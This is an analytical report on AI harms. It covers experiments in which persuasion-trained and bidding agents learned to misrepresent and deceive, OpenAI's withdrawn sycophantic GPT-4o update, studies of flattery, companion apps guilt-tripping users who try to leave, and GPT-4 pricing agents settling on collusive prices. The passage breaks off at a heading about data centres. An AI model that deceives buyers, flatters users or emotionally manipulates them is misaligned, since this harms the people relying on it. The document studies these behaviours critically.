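The silicone case comes from an experiment in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025). El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to win over simulated audiences. Each model has about 8 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The models turned product descriptions into sales pitches, candidates' biographies into campaign speeches, and news articles into social media posts. El and Zou instructed them to stay faithful to the source.

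For each source, a model wrote two messages, and an audience of 20 personas chose between them. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, played all 20, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou then trained the models in two ways. In "rejection fine-tuning", a model learned to imitate the message most of the audience chose, along with the reasoning the model had written before it. In "text feedback", the model also learned to predict what each persona had thought of the two messages.

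El and Zou tested the trained models on 1,024 new sources per task. They measured how often each one beat its untrained version, and they had GPT-4o check every message for problems. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Task and measure | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, untrained | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
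| Sales: contests won | – | 50.1 | 50.5 | – | 56.3 | 55.9 |
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Elections: contests won | – | 52.4 | 53.0 | – | 54.2 | 54.9 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Elections: populism | 26.7 | 30.0 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 24.5 | 25.0 |
| Social media: contests won | – | 55.4 | 57.5 | – | 52.8 | 52.4 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
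| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 188.6%, from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. Its misrepresentation in sales rose by as much as 57%, or about five more pitches in 1,024. These changes are small after a single round of training, but a company that ran many rounds could see larger ones.

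The measured problem increased in 18 of the 20 before-and-after comparisons. The two exceptions were for Llama's social media posts, in which disinformation fell by 14.7% with one method and 28.9% with the other, even though the posts won more likes. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by traits such as age, education and income. Misrepresentation and populism again rose in every case, but the measured problem decreased in seven of the 20 comparisons, and election disinformation did not change on average. The damage from competing for approval seems to depend partly on the audience.

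The labels are also broader than they sound. A message was labeled "disinformation" if it contained any number missing from the source, so a true figure that the model had learned elsewhere would count. "Populism" meant charged phrases such as "fight for the people", which honest candidates use too. Misrepresentation in sales is the clearest harm of the five, but its link to sales success is weak. Qwen's misrepresentation grew most under the method that barely improved its sales. The paper's abstract makes the link look stronger by pairing Llama's best sales result, a gain of 6.3 points, with a 14% rise in misrepresentation that came from the other training method. The method that produced the 6.3-point gain raised misrepresentation by 5.7%.

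El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on people. They showed 38 participants pairs of pitches for 49 products and asked which made them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% it achieved with the simulated audience. Persuasion learned from simulated shoppers therefore carried over to real people. The test did not examine whether people believed false claims, and participants bought nothing, so they could not discover that a product differed from its description.

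### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

Competition can change a model's behaviour without any retraining. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had AI agents bid for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each agent had a private profile of its real abilities, costs and timelines. GPT-4o played the client and saw only the bidders' claims, while another instance of GPT-4o compared the claims with the profiles. After a session, each agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions.

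Although their instructions didn't mention deception, the six models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions before any rewriting and in 90% to 98% afterwards. The amount of deception rose more clearly than the share of sessions containing it. GPT-5's share of turns with deceptive content rose from 64% to 78%, and the share of contracts it won rose from 6% to 48%.

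Honesty could also win, despite the paper's subtitle claim that "deception wins". When Ying and colleagues told agents to prioritise truthful strategies as they rewrote their instructions, Gemini won every contract, although these agents were still deceptive in roughly 40% of their turns. Deceptive strategies had the advantage in new settings. In nine unfamiliar scenarios, Qwen won every time with instructions rewritten for deception and 67% of the time with instructions rewritten for honesty.

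Falsehoods were far more common here than in El and Zou's experiment, probably because of the task. A seller can describe a decent product truthfully and still sell it, while a bidder who lacks the skills for a job gains little by admitting it. Both experiments leave out what happens after the sale. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation may miss the long-run effects of reputation, and El and Zou suggest that real users might penalise fabrication. A contractor that misses a promised deadline, for example, may not be hired again. The experiments are therefore good evidence that models can learn to deceive when deception is profitable and goes undetected, but weaker evidence about markets with repeat customers.

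### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that gave more weight to users' approval. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday, April 27, to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

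OpenAI published its explanation four days later. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

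Before the release, expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the automated test results generally looked good, none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update because of those users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good.

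By OpenAI's account, the update failed at direct alignment, because the company's published guidelines discourage sycophancy. A company that wanted only approval from a test group would have considered it a success. OpenAI is describing its own update, but the account reflects badly enough on the company to be credible. It shows that ordinary product testing can select for flattery even when nobody intends it.

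Users disagreed about whether ChatGPT's flattery was bad for them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that users expressed serious concern in about 9% of the discussions it analysed, for example that constant validation could lead people to cut off friends. Some lost confidence in their own work once they realised the praise had been empty. Others valued the support and used the chatbot as a kind of therapist.

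### What flattery does to people's judgment

The best-known experiments on this question concern personal conflicts. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, on average. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models took the poster's side in 51% of cases.

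In the 2025 preprint's next experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of a chatbot. One version had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite. People who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

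The comparison may overstate the effect of flattery. One group was told they were right and the other that they were wrong, so some of the difference could come from the criticism. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and say that people often took "neutral" answers as approval. The harm from flattery is also hard to measure, because the researchers had only the participant's side of each story, and a person who was not at fault may be right not to apologise. If the participant was at fault, part of the harm is an externality, because it falls on the other person in the quarrel.

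*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral chatbot, made by having the model strip validating language from its answers in a second pass. In an additional study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with a flattering chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or see the other side less well, than a conversation with the neutral one did. Those outcomes aren't identical to those Cheng and colleagues measured, but the result suggests that disapproval accounted for a good part of the earlier effect.

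Their main trial followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those with a chatbot talked to it every other day about personal matters, mostly situations in which they were considering something unwise. People with the flattering version felt better and more understood after their conversations than people with the neutral one. But they were slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70. They spent just as much time with others, and their emotional wellbeing was no different. The researchers' explanation is that a chatbot that always understands makes friends and family seem less understanding by comparison. The internality was small after three weeks, and nobody yet knows whether it grows over years or levels off.

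The most recent large experiment, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), found a benefit. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest, how much money to share with a stranger or what to forecast for the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided alone, while others discussed the decision with either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic.

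Conlon and Schwardmann found that the ordinary chatbot brought people on opposite sides of a question closer by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the original gap, even though 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. On questions with a correct answer, people also became more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations. The extra-sycophantic chatbot, 77% of whose considerations supported the user's leaning, left the gap about where it was without any chatbot. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected the two sides to end up further apart.

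Flattery therefore reduced the value of the advice, but ordinary advice still contained enough facts and counterarguments to help. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect a chatbot to lean their way and discount what it tells them. Consistent with this, people who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than less frequent users did. Discounting may not work in a quarrel with a partner, where the chatbot has only the user's account and few outside facts to offer. The conflict studies and this one probably reached different results because personal disputes and investment choices are different problems. Judging whether the benefits in one area outweigh the possible harm in the other would require an estimate of how much people use chatbots for each.

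### Heavy use and loneliness

A chatbot could also harm people by taking up time they would have spent with others. Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a four-week trial of ChatGPT with 981 people (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Participants had to talk to the chatbot for at least five minutes a day.

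People who spent more time with the chatbot finished the trial lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot at random but not the time people spent with it, so someone whose month was going badly may have talked to it more. News reports about such results can easily get the cause backwards. Average loneliness and time spent socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain either change.

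The randomised comparisons gave small and mixed results. With time of use held constant, people using either voice were less lonely than people using text, by 0.03 or 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4. Personal conversations raised loneliness by about the same amount but lowered dependence. People used the expressive voice for about six minutes a day and text for just over four, so if a design does harm by keeping people talking longer, holding time constant hides some of that harm.

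The averages also don't show how unevenly people use chatbots. For the companion paper *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. Most users treated the chatbot as a tool, and only a minority considered it a friend.

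Trials of this size can't detect rare but serious harms. Suppose a chatbot seriously injured one user in 100,000. A trial with 981 people would have about a 1% chance of including one such case, but 10,000 of the billion people who were using ChatGPT each week by 2026 would be injured. Evidence about harms this rare has to come from sources such as the companies' records, medical data and the courts.

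### Companion apps and the lawsuits

Companion apps offer a character that acts as a friend, partner or confidant. Fang and colleagues cite estimates that people spend about four times as long with companion chatbots as with ChatGPT. Their makers have a reason to keep conversations going, and some of the apps do so when a user tries to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and two colleagues examined how popular companion apps replied when users said goodbye. More than a third of the replies used an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss.

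De Freitas and colleagues then tried these tactics on American adults in controlled chats. Some made people send many more messages after saying goodbye, but out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. This resembles the "moreishness" in Kleinberg and colleagues' model of feeds, where a longer visit can be a worse one. The tactics also made people more inclined to stop using the app. One of the apps, a wellness app called Flourish, did not use them, so a companion app can evidently be built without them.

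Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states followed on October 14, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that OpenAI falsely told the public ChatGPT was safe, particularly for children. They also allege that the chatbot fed users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and in some cases helped with suicide or violence or did nothing to discourage it. More than a dozen private lawsuits allege harm to individuals. OpenAI replies that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would like to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

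Courts will have to decide whether these allegations are true. As with the Los Angeles verdict on social media, even a finding against OpenAI wouldn't settle whether the product does more harm than good. But the trials may produce valuable evidence, because they can force a company to hand over internal records of what it knew about harm to users and when.

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, the best-known companion service, alleging that its chatbot was responsible for her 14-year-old son's suicide. Other families then sued as well. In late 2025 the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. It agreed to settle with several of the families in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the deaths in those cases.

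Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. It had once been worth more than $1 billion, as Futurism notes in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In November, TechSpot reported that attorneys general from 42 jurisdictions had objected to the possible sale of users' chats. In early December, Character.AI said that a buyer had won its platform at auction for a little over $32 million, pending a court's approval. The service is to continue, and the new owner will receive adult users' data but not the accounts or data of under-18s. Companies also fail because they spend more than they earn, so the bankruptcy doesn't prove that the product was harmful or that the lawsuits caused the company to fail.

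### Does competition make models flatter more?

Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little reason to make their models franker, because people prefer flattering models and say they will return to them. The researchers doubt that market forces alone will solve the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues found a similar preference. When 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. They said it understood them best, but not that it gave the most useful advice. OpenAI's decision to release its April 2025 update fits this pattern.

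OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Enough people disliked the new version that the company would have lost goodwill, and perhaps customers, by keeping it. A test group's first impression had poorly predicted what users would think once everybody had the model.

Conlon and Schwardmann tested the argument more directly by asking participants to rate the chatbot after each decision and say whether they wanted the same one again. Participants found the extra-sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for it again. They preferred GPT-5.2 to the older GPT-4o by a larger margin, but not because it flattered them more.

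They also sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chat products in September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. This imbalance has shown no significant trend in either direction since 2024, though it should have grown if the market rewarded ever more flattery.

These findings are consistent if people like some flattery but not too much. In the formula above, *w* would then be over one half when a model is blunt and under one half when it already flatters heavily, so training on approval would push a model towards the level of flattery that users like best and no further. This would explain why the neutral chatbot lost to the flattering one in one study while the extra-sycophantic chatbot lost to the ordinary one in another. It would also explain why models that anyone can download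 and run for free are sycophantic, since their makers also train on people's preferences.

The amount of flattery users like best may not be the amount that is best for them. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the chatbot moved people less from their first inclination on tasks where a larger share of its arguments supported that inclination. A somewhat franker model might therefore have given better advice, although they didn't test one. The ordinary model did some good in these decisions compared with no chatbot, but it may have done harm compared with a franker one that a company could feasibly build. Companies have little reason to find out, given the evidence that users enjoy a moderate amount of flattery.

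Commercial pressure to flatter may be stronger for companion apps, which Conlon and Schwardmann's survey of general-purpose models did not cover. People use ChatGPT for many tasks that flattery can spoil, such as getting help with a spreadsheet or a legal form. Companion app users mainly want company, so they have fewer chances to discover that the app's agreement was worthless.

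## Algorithms that set prices and decide claims

Pricing and claims software affects what people pay and whether an insurer covers their care, so its harm is easier to express in money than that of feeds and chatbots, which affect what people see and believe. The harm is also easy to exaggerate, because much of what buyers lose is a transfer to sellers rather than a net loss to society.

### How two programs can avoid competing

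Suppose two shops sell the same product, which costs them $10 a unit. At a price of *p* dollars, buyers want 20 × (22 − *p*) units a week. They all buy from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices match. Prices are in whole dollars.

| Prices | Each shop's weekly profit | Buyers' surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge $11 | $110 | $1,210 | $1,430 |
| Both charge $16 | $360 | $360 | $1,080 |
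| One charges $15, the other $16 | $700 and $0 | $490 | $1,190 |

If each shop cares only about the current week, the price falls to $11, because at any higher shared price a shop earns more by charging a dollar less. Over several weeks, however, a price cut can reduce a shop's total earnings. A shop that cuts its price from $16 to $15 earns $700 that week instead of $360. But if the other shop responds by charging $11 for two weeks, and the first has to match it, the first shop earns $920 over the three weeks, compared with $1,080 if it had stayed at $16. Two shops that expect this response can keep the price at $16 without speaking to each other.

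Buyers lose $850 a week when the price is $16 instead of $11. The shops gain $500 of that. The other $350 is *deadweight loss*, value that nobody receives, because buyers give up 100 units that were worth more to them than the $10 each unit cost to supply. Deadweight loss is 41% of the buyers' loss here, against about 4% in the earlier example of the retailer with pricing software, because this price rise cuts sales by nearly half, compared with 2% in that example.

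Software can learn this behaviour by trial and error. In a method called Q-learning, a program keeps an estimate of the long-run profit from each price it could charge, given the prices in the last round. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate and occasionally picks one at random. After each round it updates the estimate for the price it chose:

**new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for next round)**

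Here *α* is the speed of learning and *δ* is the weight on future profit. A program that tries $15 earns $700 immediately. The rival sells nothing at $16, so its program may cut its price too, which lowers the profit the first program can expect in the next round. The last term in the formula then lowers the estimate for $15. After enough rounds, the program stops undercutting.

### Evidence that it happens

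*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested Q-learning pricing programs in simulated markets. The programs typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that perfect collusion would have brought. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round, the other cut its price in response, and both gradually returned to the old level. The high prices therefore came from learned punishment, not from a failure to learn how to compete. However, the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds in a market that hardly changed, and few real sellers have those conditions.

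The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available around 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2020), didn't know which stations had bought it, so they looked for sudden changes in how often and how quickly each station adjusted its prices. Where two stations competed, profit margins didn't change if only one appeared to adopt the software, but rose by 28% if both did. The increase took about a year to appear, which is consistent with the programs having to learn. Stations without local competitors saw no increase, which counts against the explanation that the software simply predicted demand better. The researchers never saw the code, though, and their method must have misclassified some stations.

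Language models can arrive at high prices without a long training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. The instructions asked for long-run profit and didn't mention collusion, yet prices settled above the competitive level. The agents' written plans often mentioned the danger of a price war. Adding a reminder that lower prices can win more sales brought prices down, but not to the competitive level. Seemingly harmless wording in a company's instructions can therefore affect what its customers pay.

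### RealPage and rents

RealPage, a Texas software company, gave competing landlords a more direct way to align their rents. The US Justice Department sued it in 2024, alleging that landlords sent RealPage private data, such as the rents on signed leases, and that the software used the pooled data to recommend a rent for each flat. Landlords could reject a recommendation, but the department said RealPage had made it easier to accept one.

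Rent-setting software may also do some good. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2024), Calder-Wang and Kim found that buildings using it lowered rents and filled more flats in downturns, but raised rents in booms. The study also found that the rents were more consistent with coordination than with independent pricing.

The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated in December 2024 that anticompetitive pricing cost renters in the affected buildings an average of $70 a month, or $3.8 billion in total in 2023. Most of this money went to landlords. The net loss to society is smaller and comes from flats that stood empty and people who settled for somewhere worse. The estimate doesn't separate out this loss. Renters are usually poorer than the owners of large apartment companies, so a good part of the transfer would still count as harm if poorer people's welfare is given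 more weight.

Renters filed their own lawsuits in late 2022 and early 2023 against RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators. A federal court in Tennessee has approved the settlements, as Strupp reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (2026). The $359,925,000 fund covers people who rented in buildings licensed to use the software at any time from October 18, 2018 to November 21, 2025, according to the official settlement site, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*.

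The settlements cover just over seven years of rent, but the fund is less than a tenth of the official estimate of renters' losses in 2023 alone. The defendants deny wrongdoing and have agreed to change some of their practices.

RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025, without a fine or an admission of wrongdoing. It agreed to stop using competitors' private data when recommending rents, to train its models on private data only if the data is at least a year old, to redesign features that discouraged rent cuts, and to accept a court-appointed monitor. Several states are still pursuing their own claims. RealPage argues that the federal deal leaves them nothing to sue over, and the states dispute this, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

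In October 2025, New York banned landlords from using software to coordinate rents. A California law in force since January 2026 prohibits anyone in any industry from agreeing to restrain trade through a shared pricing algorithm or coercing others to follow its prices. The law would not obviously apply to two separate programs that each learned not to undercut the other.

### Personalised prices

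Software can also set a different price for each customer, based on what it predicts that person will pay. *The Hidden Costs of AI for American Households* (Bharwani, Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes this "surveillance-based pricing" among the ways AI raises living costs. It raises some people's prices but can lower others', and the total customers pay can rise or fall.

Suppose a product costs $10 to supply, and three shoppers value it at $100, $60 and $30. The most profitable single price is $60. Two people buy, the seller earns $100, and the first shopper gains $40, for a total gain of $140. If the seller charges each person what the product is worth to them, all three buy and the total gain rises to $160, but the seller gets all of it. If the seller keeps the $60 price and offers only the third shopper a discount to $30, the total gain is also $160, and nobody is worse off than when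 everyone was charged $60.

If the software overestimates what the second shopper will pay and sets the price at $65, that shopper leaves and the total falls to $110. The seller still earns more than the $100 it made with a single price, so it has no reason to go back to one.

Dubé and Misra tested personalised prices on business customers of ZipRecruiter, a recruitment site, for *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023). They estimated that personalisation would raise profit by 19% compared with the best single price. Customers as a group would lose, even though more than 60% of them would pay less. But customers' welfare could rise under some measures of welfare that give extra weight to those who are worse off.

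### When AI shopping agents help buyers

Shoppers can also use AI agents, which compare offers and then recommend a product or buy one. These agents can find cheaper sellers and read terms that most people skip, but sellers and platforms can adapt to their mistakes.

One such mistake is favoring whatever appears near the top of a list. In *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, Affonso (2026) simulated a platform, six sellers and an agent with this and other biases. The agent was a formula based on tests of real models. The platform learned how much weight to give sellers' payments when ranking products, and the sellers learned how aggressively to write their descriptions. Affonso measured buyers' surplus as the chosen product's quality minus its price.

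| Who adapts to the agent | Buyers' surplus | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.303 | – |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | –27.0% |
| Both | 0.191 | –37.1% |

When the platform ranked products by quality, the better sellers had higher margins and could spend more on persuasion, so persuasion steered the agent towards better products. When the platform learned to favour payments, weaker sellers could buy the top positions, and the worst seller's share of sales rose from 5.5% to 18.6%. In another test with fixed rankings, the sellers' persuasion still helped buyers when payments had two-thirds of the weight in the ranking, and did harm only when quality had none.

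"Collusion" is a loose name for this, since nobody punishes anyone for competing. The platform and the sellers each respond to the same weakness. The 37.1% leaves out the profits of the platform and the sellers, so it is not a loss to society as a whole. The loss to society comes from the agent buying worse products.

A more accurate agent might not solve the problem. In *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, Ning (2026) had a language model choose between two sellers' subscription contracts. The model picked the best offer 84% of the time with a calculator, but only 69% of the time when it was given each contract's verified total cost instead. Buyers did better with the calculator when the offers were fixed. Ning then worked out which markups and contract wordings the sellers would choose in response to each version of the agent. In the worst equilibrium for buyers, their surplus was 53 units with verified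 totals and 33 with the calculator.

The reversal can happen because a seller cares about the prices at which the agent makes mistakes, as well as how often it makes them. A few mistakes at very profitable prices can encourage sellers to charge those prices. But the result is fragile. When Ning resampled the scenarios and solved the game again, the advantage of verified totals ranged from minus 13 to plus 34 units.

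*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) compares an assistant that shortlists two products with an agent that chooses one. The model has three products of high, middle and low quality, and a platform that normally shows only two. Shoppers who compare products themselves give too much weight to price or quality, whichever stands out. If the platform normally shows the high- and low-quality products, the prices of both fall when an assistant also finds the middle one. Shoppers gain overall, but some lose.

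For example, suppose a shopper values the best product at $100 and used to buy it for $60, a gain of $40. Its price falls to $58, and the assistant lists it beside a middle-quality product that is worth $70 to the shopper and sells for $35. The price gap stands out, so the shopper counts each dollar of quality as only 70 cents. The best product then seems to offer a gain of $12 and the cheaper one $14. The shopper buys the cheaper one and gains $35, which is $5 less than before, although the assistant ranked both products correctly.

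An AI agent that chooses for shoppers can raise prices by correcting their mistakes about quality. If the platform normally shows the high- and middle-quality products, shoppers tend to undervalue the difference in quality, which holds prices down. An agent values the difference fully, so the better product's maker can charge more. Guo and colleagues find that, compared with the platform's best design without AI, its preferred AI design can help both the platform and shoppers, hurt both, or help one at the other's expense.

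### Why wrongful refusals can pay

A health insurer saves money when it refuses a claim, even if the refusal is wrong, unless the patient appeals. Suppose the care costs *C*, patients appeal a share *a* of refusals, a share *r* of appeals succeed, and each appeal costs the insurer *k* to handle:

**average saving per refusal = C × (1 − a × r) − a × k**

An insurer that refuses to pay for $10,000 of care saves an average of only $500 if every patient appeals, assuming each appeal costs the insurer $500 and 90% succeed. If only 0.2% of patients appeal, it saves an average of $9,981 per refusal and has little financial reason to correct software that refuses too often.

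Those appeal figures come from a lawsuit against UnitedHealth. Across Medicare Advantage, the private plans that provide Medicare benefits to older and disabled Americans, insurers refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of the refusals and won more than 80% of those appeals (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*). Nobody challenged the other 2.8 million or so. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the unchallenged refusals were likely wrong less often than the appealed ones. But if even a quarter of them were wrong, about 700,000 wrongful refusals went uncorrected, more than twice as many as patients overturned on appeal.

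A refusal can still be good for society. If care that costs $10,000 is worth only $4,000 to the patient, refusing it saves society $6,000, although the patient is worse off. If the care is worth $15,000 to a patient who goes without it, society loses $5,000. If the patient's family pays for it instead, the $10,000 is a transfer from the family to the insurer. The effect of claims software on society therefore depends on which care it leads insurers to refuse, and appeals show which care was refused in only a small fraction of cases.

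### The nH Predict lawsuit

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a proposed class action filed in November 2023 over nH Predict. The program, built by UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, estimates how long patients will need to stay in a nursing facility by comparing them with past patients.

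The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the program's predictions to override doctors, and that it knew of a 90% error rate. That figure is the share of challenged refusals that were reversed, so it doesn't show how often the program was wrong overall. Potter, a critic of the industry, also points to internal documents in which naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. Staff who missed the target risked discipline.

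UnitedHealth Group denies that the nH Predict program refuses care. Its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that only physicians can refuse coverage, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the program. Care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve care but not refuse it. They use the predictions to plan patients' discharges and to help decide when to review a case. The company adds that Congress wanted private plans to control unnecessary spending.

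Both accounts could be partly true. A prediction that prompts an early review can send more cases to a physician for possible refusal, even if the physician never sees the prediction. A target tied to the predicted length of stay would add to the pressure to refuse.

A US Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that the rate at which UnitedHealthcare refused to cover care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The company had begun using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. They may have contributed to the increase, but the pandemic disrupted care in those years, and naviHealth brought new staff and procedures as well as software. The Senate's figures cover requests for advance approval, and UnitedHealth maintains that its physicians never relied on nH Predict to refuse those.

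A judge dismissed most of the claims in February 2025 because federal Medicare law overrides them. The surviving claims allege that UnitedHealth broke its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to hand over documents about how it developed and used nH Predict, the savings it expected from buying naviHealth, and the incentives of staff who recommended care (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). These documents could show whether predictions influenced refusals, though the company does not have to hand over the source code or underlying data.

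The plaintiffs also want compensation for everyone who overpaid for a plan worth less than promised, according to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026). On September 1, 2026, the court let UnitedHealth add the defence that courts can't second-guess premiums filed with a regulator. It also extended the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to October 14 and asked both sides to propose other changes to the timetable. Under the schedule set in May, the plaintiffs had until December 31 to ask the court to certify the class, and the case was to be ready for trial in December 2027. The court has not yet decided whether nH Predict replaced physicians' judgment.

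### When people can't leave

The plaintiffs' central complaint is that UnitedHealth described one way of making decisions and used another. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2026) analyses this kind of mismatch mathematically. *Performative prediction* is the study of predictions that change the behaviour they are meant to predict. If a bank publishes its credit-scoring model, for example, applicants change their finances to score better. The bank could then secretly use a different model to make its decisions.

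In the paper's notation, people respond to a disclosed model *θ_D*, while the company makes decisions with *θ_M*. The company chooses both to minimise its average loss:

**company's loss = average of ℓ(z; θ_M), where the data z come from D(θ_D)**

*D(θ_D)* describes how people behave after seeing the disclosed model. A company free to use a different model from the one it discloses can still choose to use the same one, as an honest company does, so it can never do worse than an honest company. Under standard assumptions, it does strictly better whenever an honest company would want to change its model after seeing how people responded to it.

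One of the paper's examples is an airline that shows one fare on a price-comparison site and charges a higher one at booking. Suppose 300 − *s* people book when the site shows a fare of *s* dollars. An honest airline earns the most at $150, where 150 passengers bring in $22,500. An airline that shows $125 and charges $175 gets 175 passengers and $30,625. This assumes that everyone attracted by the lower fare pays the higher one.

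Real customers may notice and leave, so Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues add a penalty that grows with the square of the gap between the two models. In the airline example, if the penalty is *λ* times the square of the gap in dollars, the most profitable gap is 300/(4*λ* − 1) dollars. With *λ* = 4, the airline shows $140 and charges $160. With *λ* = 8, the gap shrinks to about $10, but no finite penalty of this form eliminates the deception.

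The model measures the gap between what a company discloses and what it does, not the effect on total welfare, so it can't show that a given deception does more harm than good. It does explain why a deception might last, since the penalty is small when people can't detect the gap or have nowhere better to go. A renter may find that most large buildings nearby use the same software, and a patient recovering from a fracture can't realistically shop for another insurer. In such cases, a regulator or a court would have to impose most of the penalty.

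## Electricity, pollution and job losses that fall on outsiders

A renter whose landlord uses RealPage, or a patient whose insurer uses nH Predict, deals with the company that uses the software, but AI also affects people who have no such dealings. A new data centre may raise their electricity prices or pollute their air, and their employers may lose customers when other companies replace staff with AI. Some of these effects are pecuniary externalities, which work only through prices. Others, such as pollution, are real externalities, which use up resources or harm people directly.

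### How a data centre raises other people's bills

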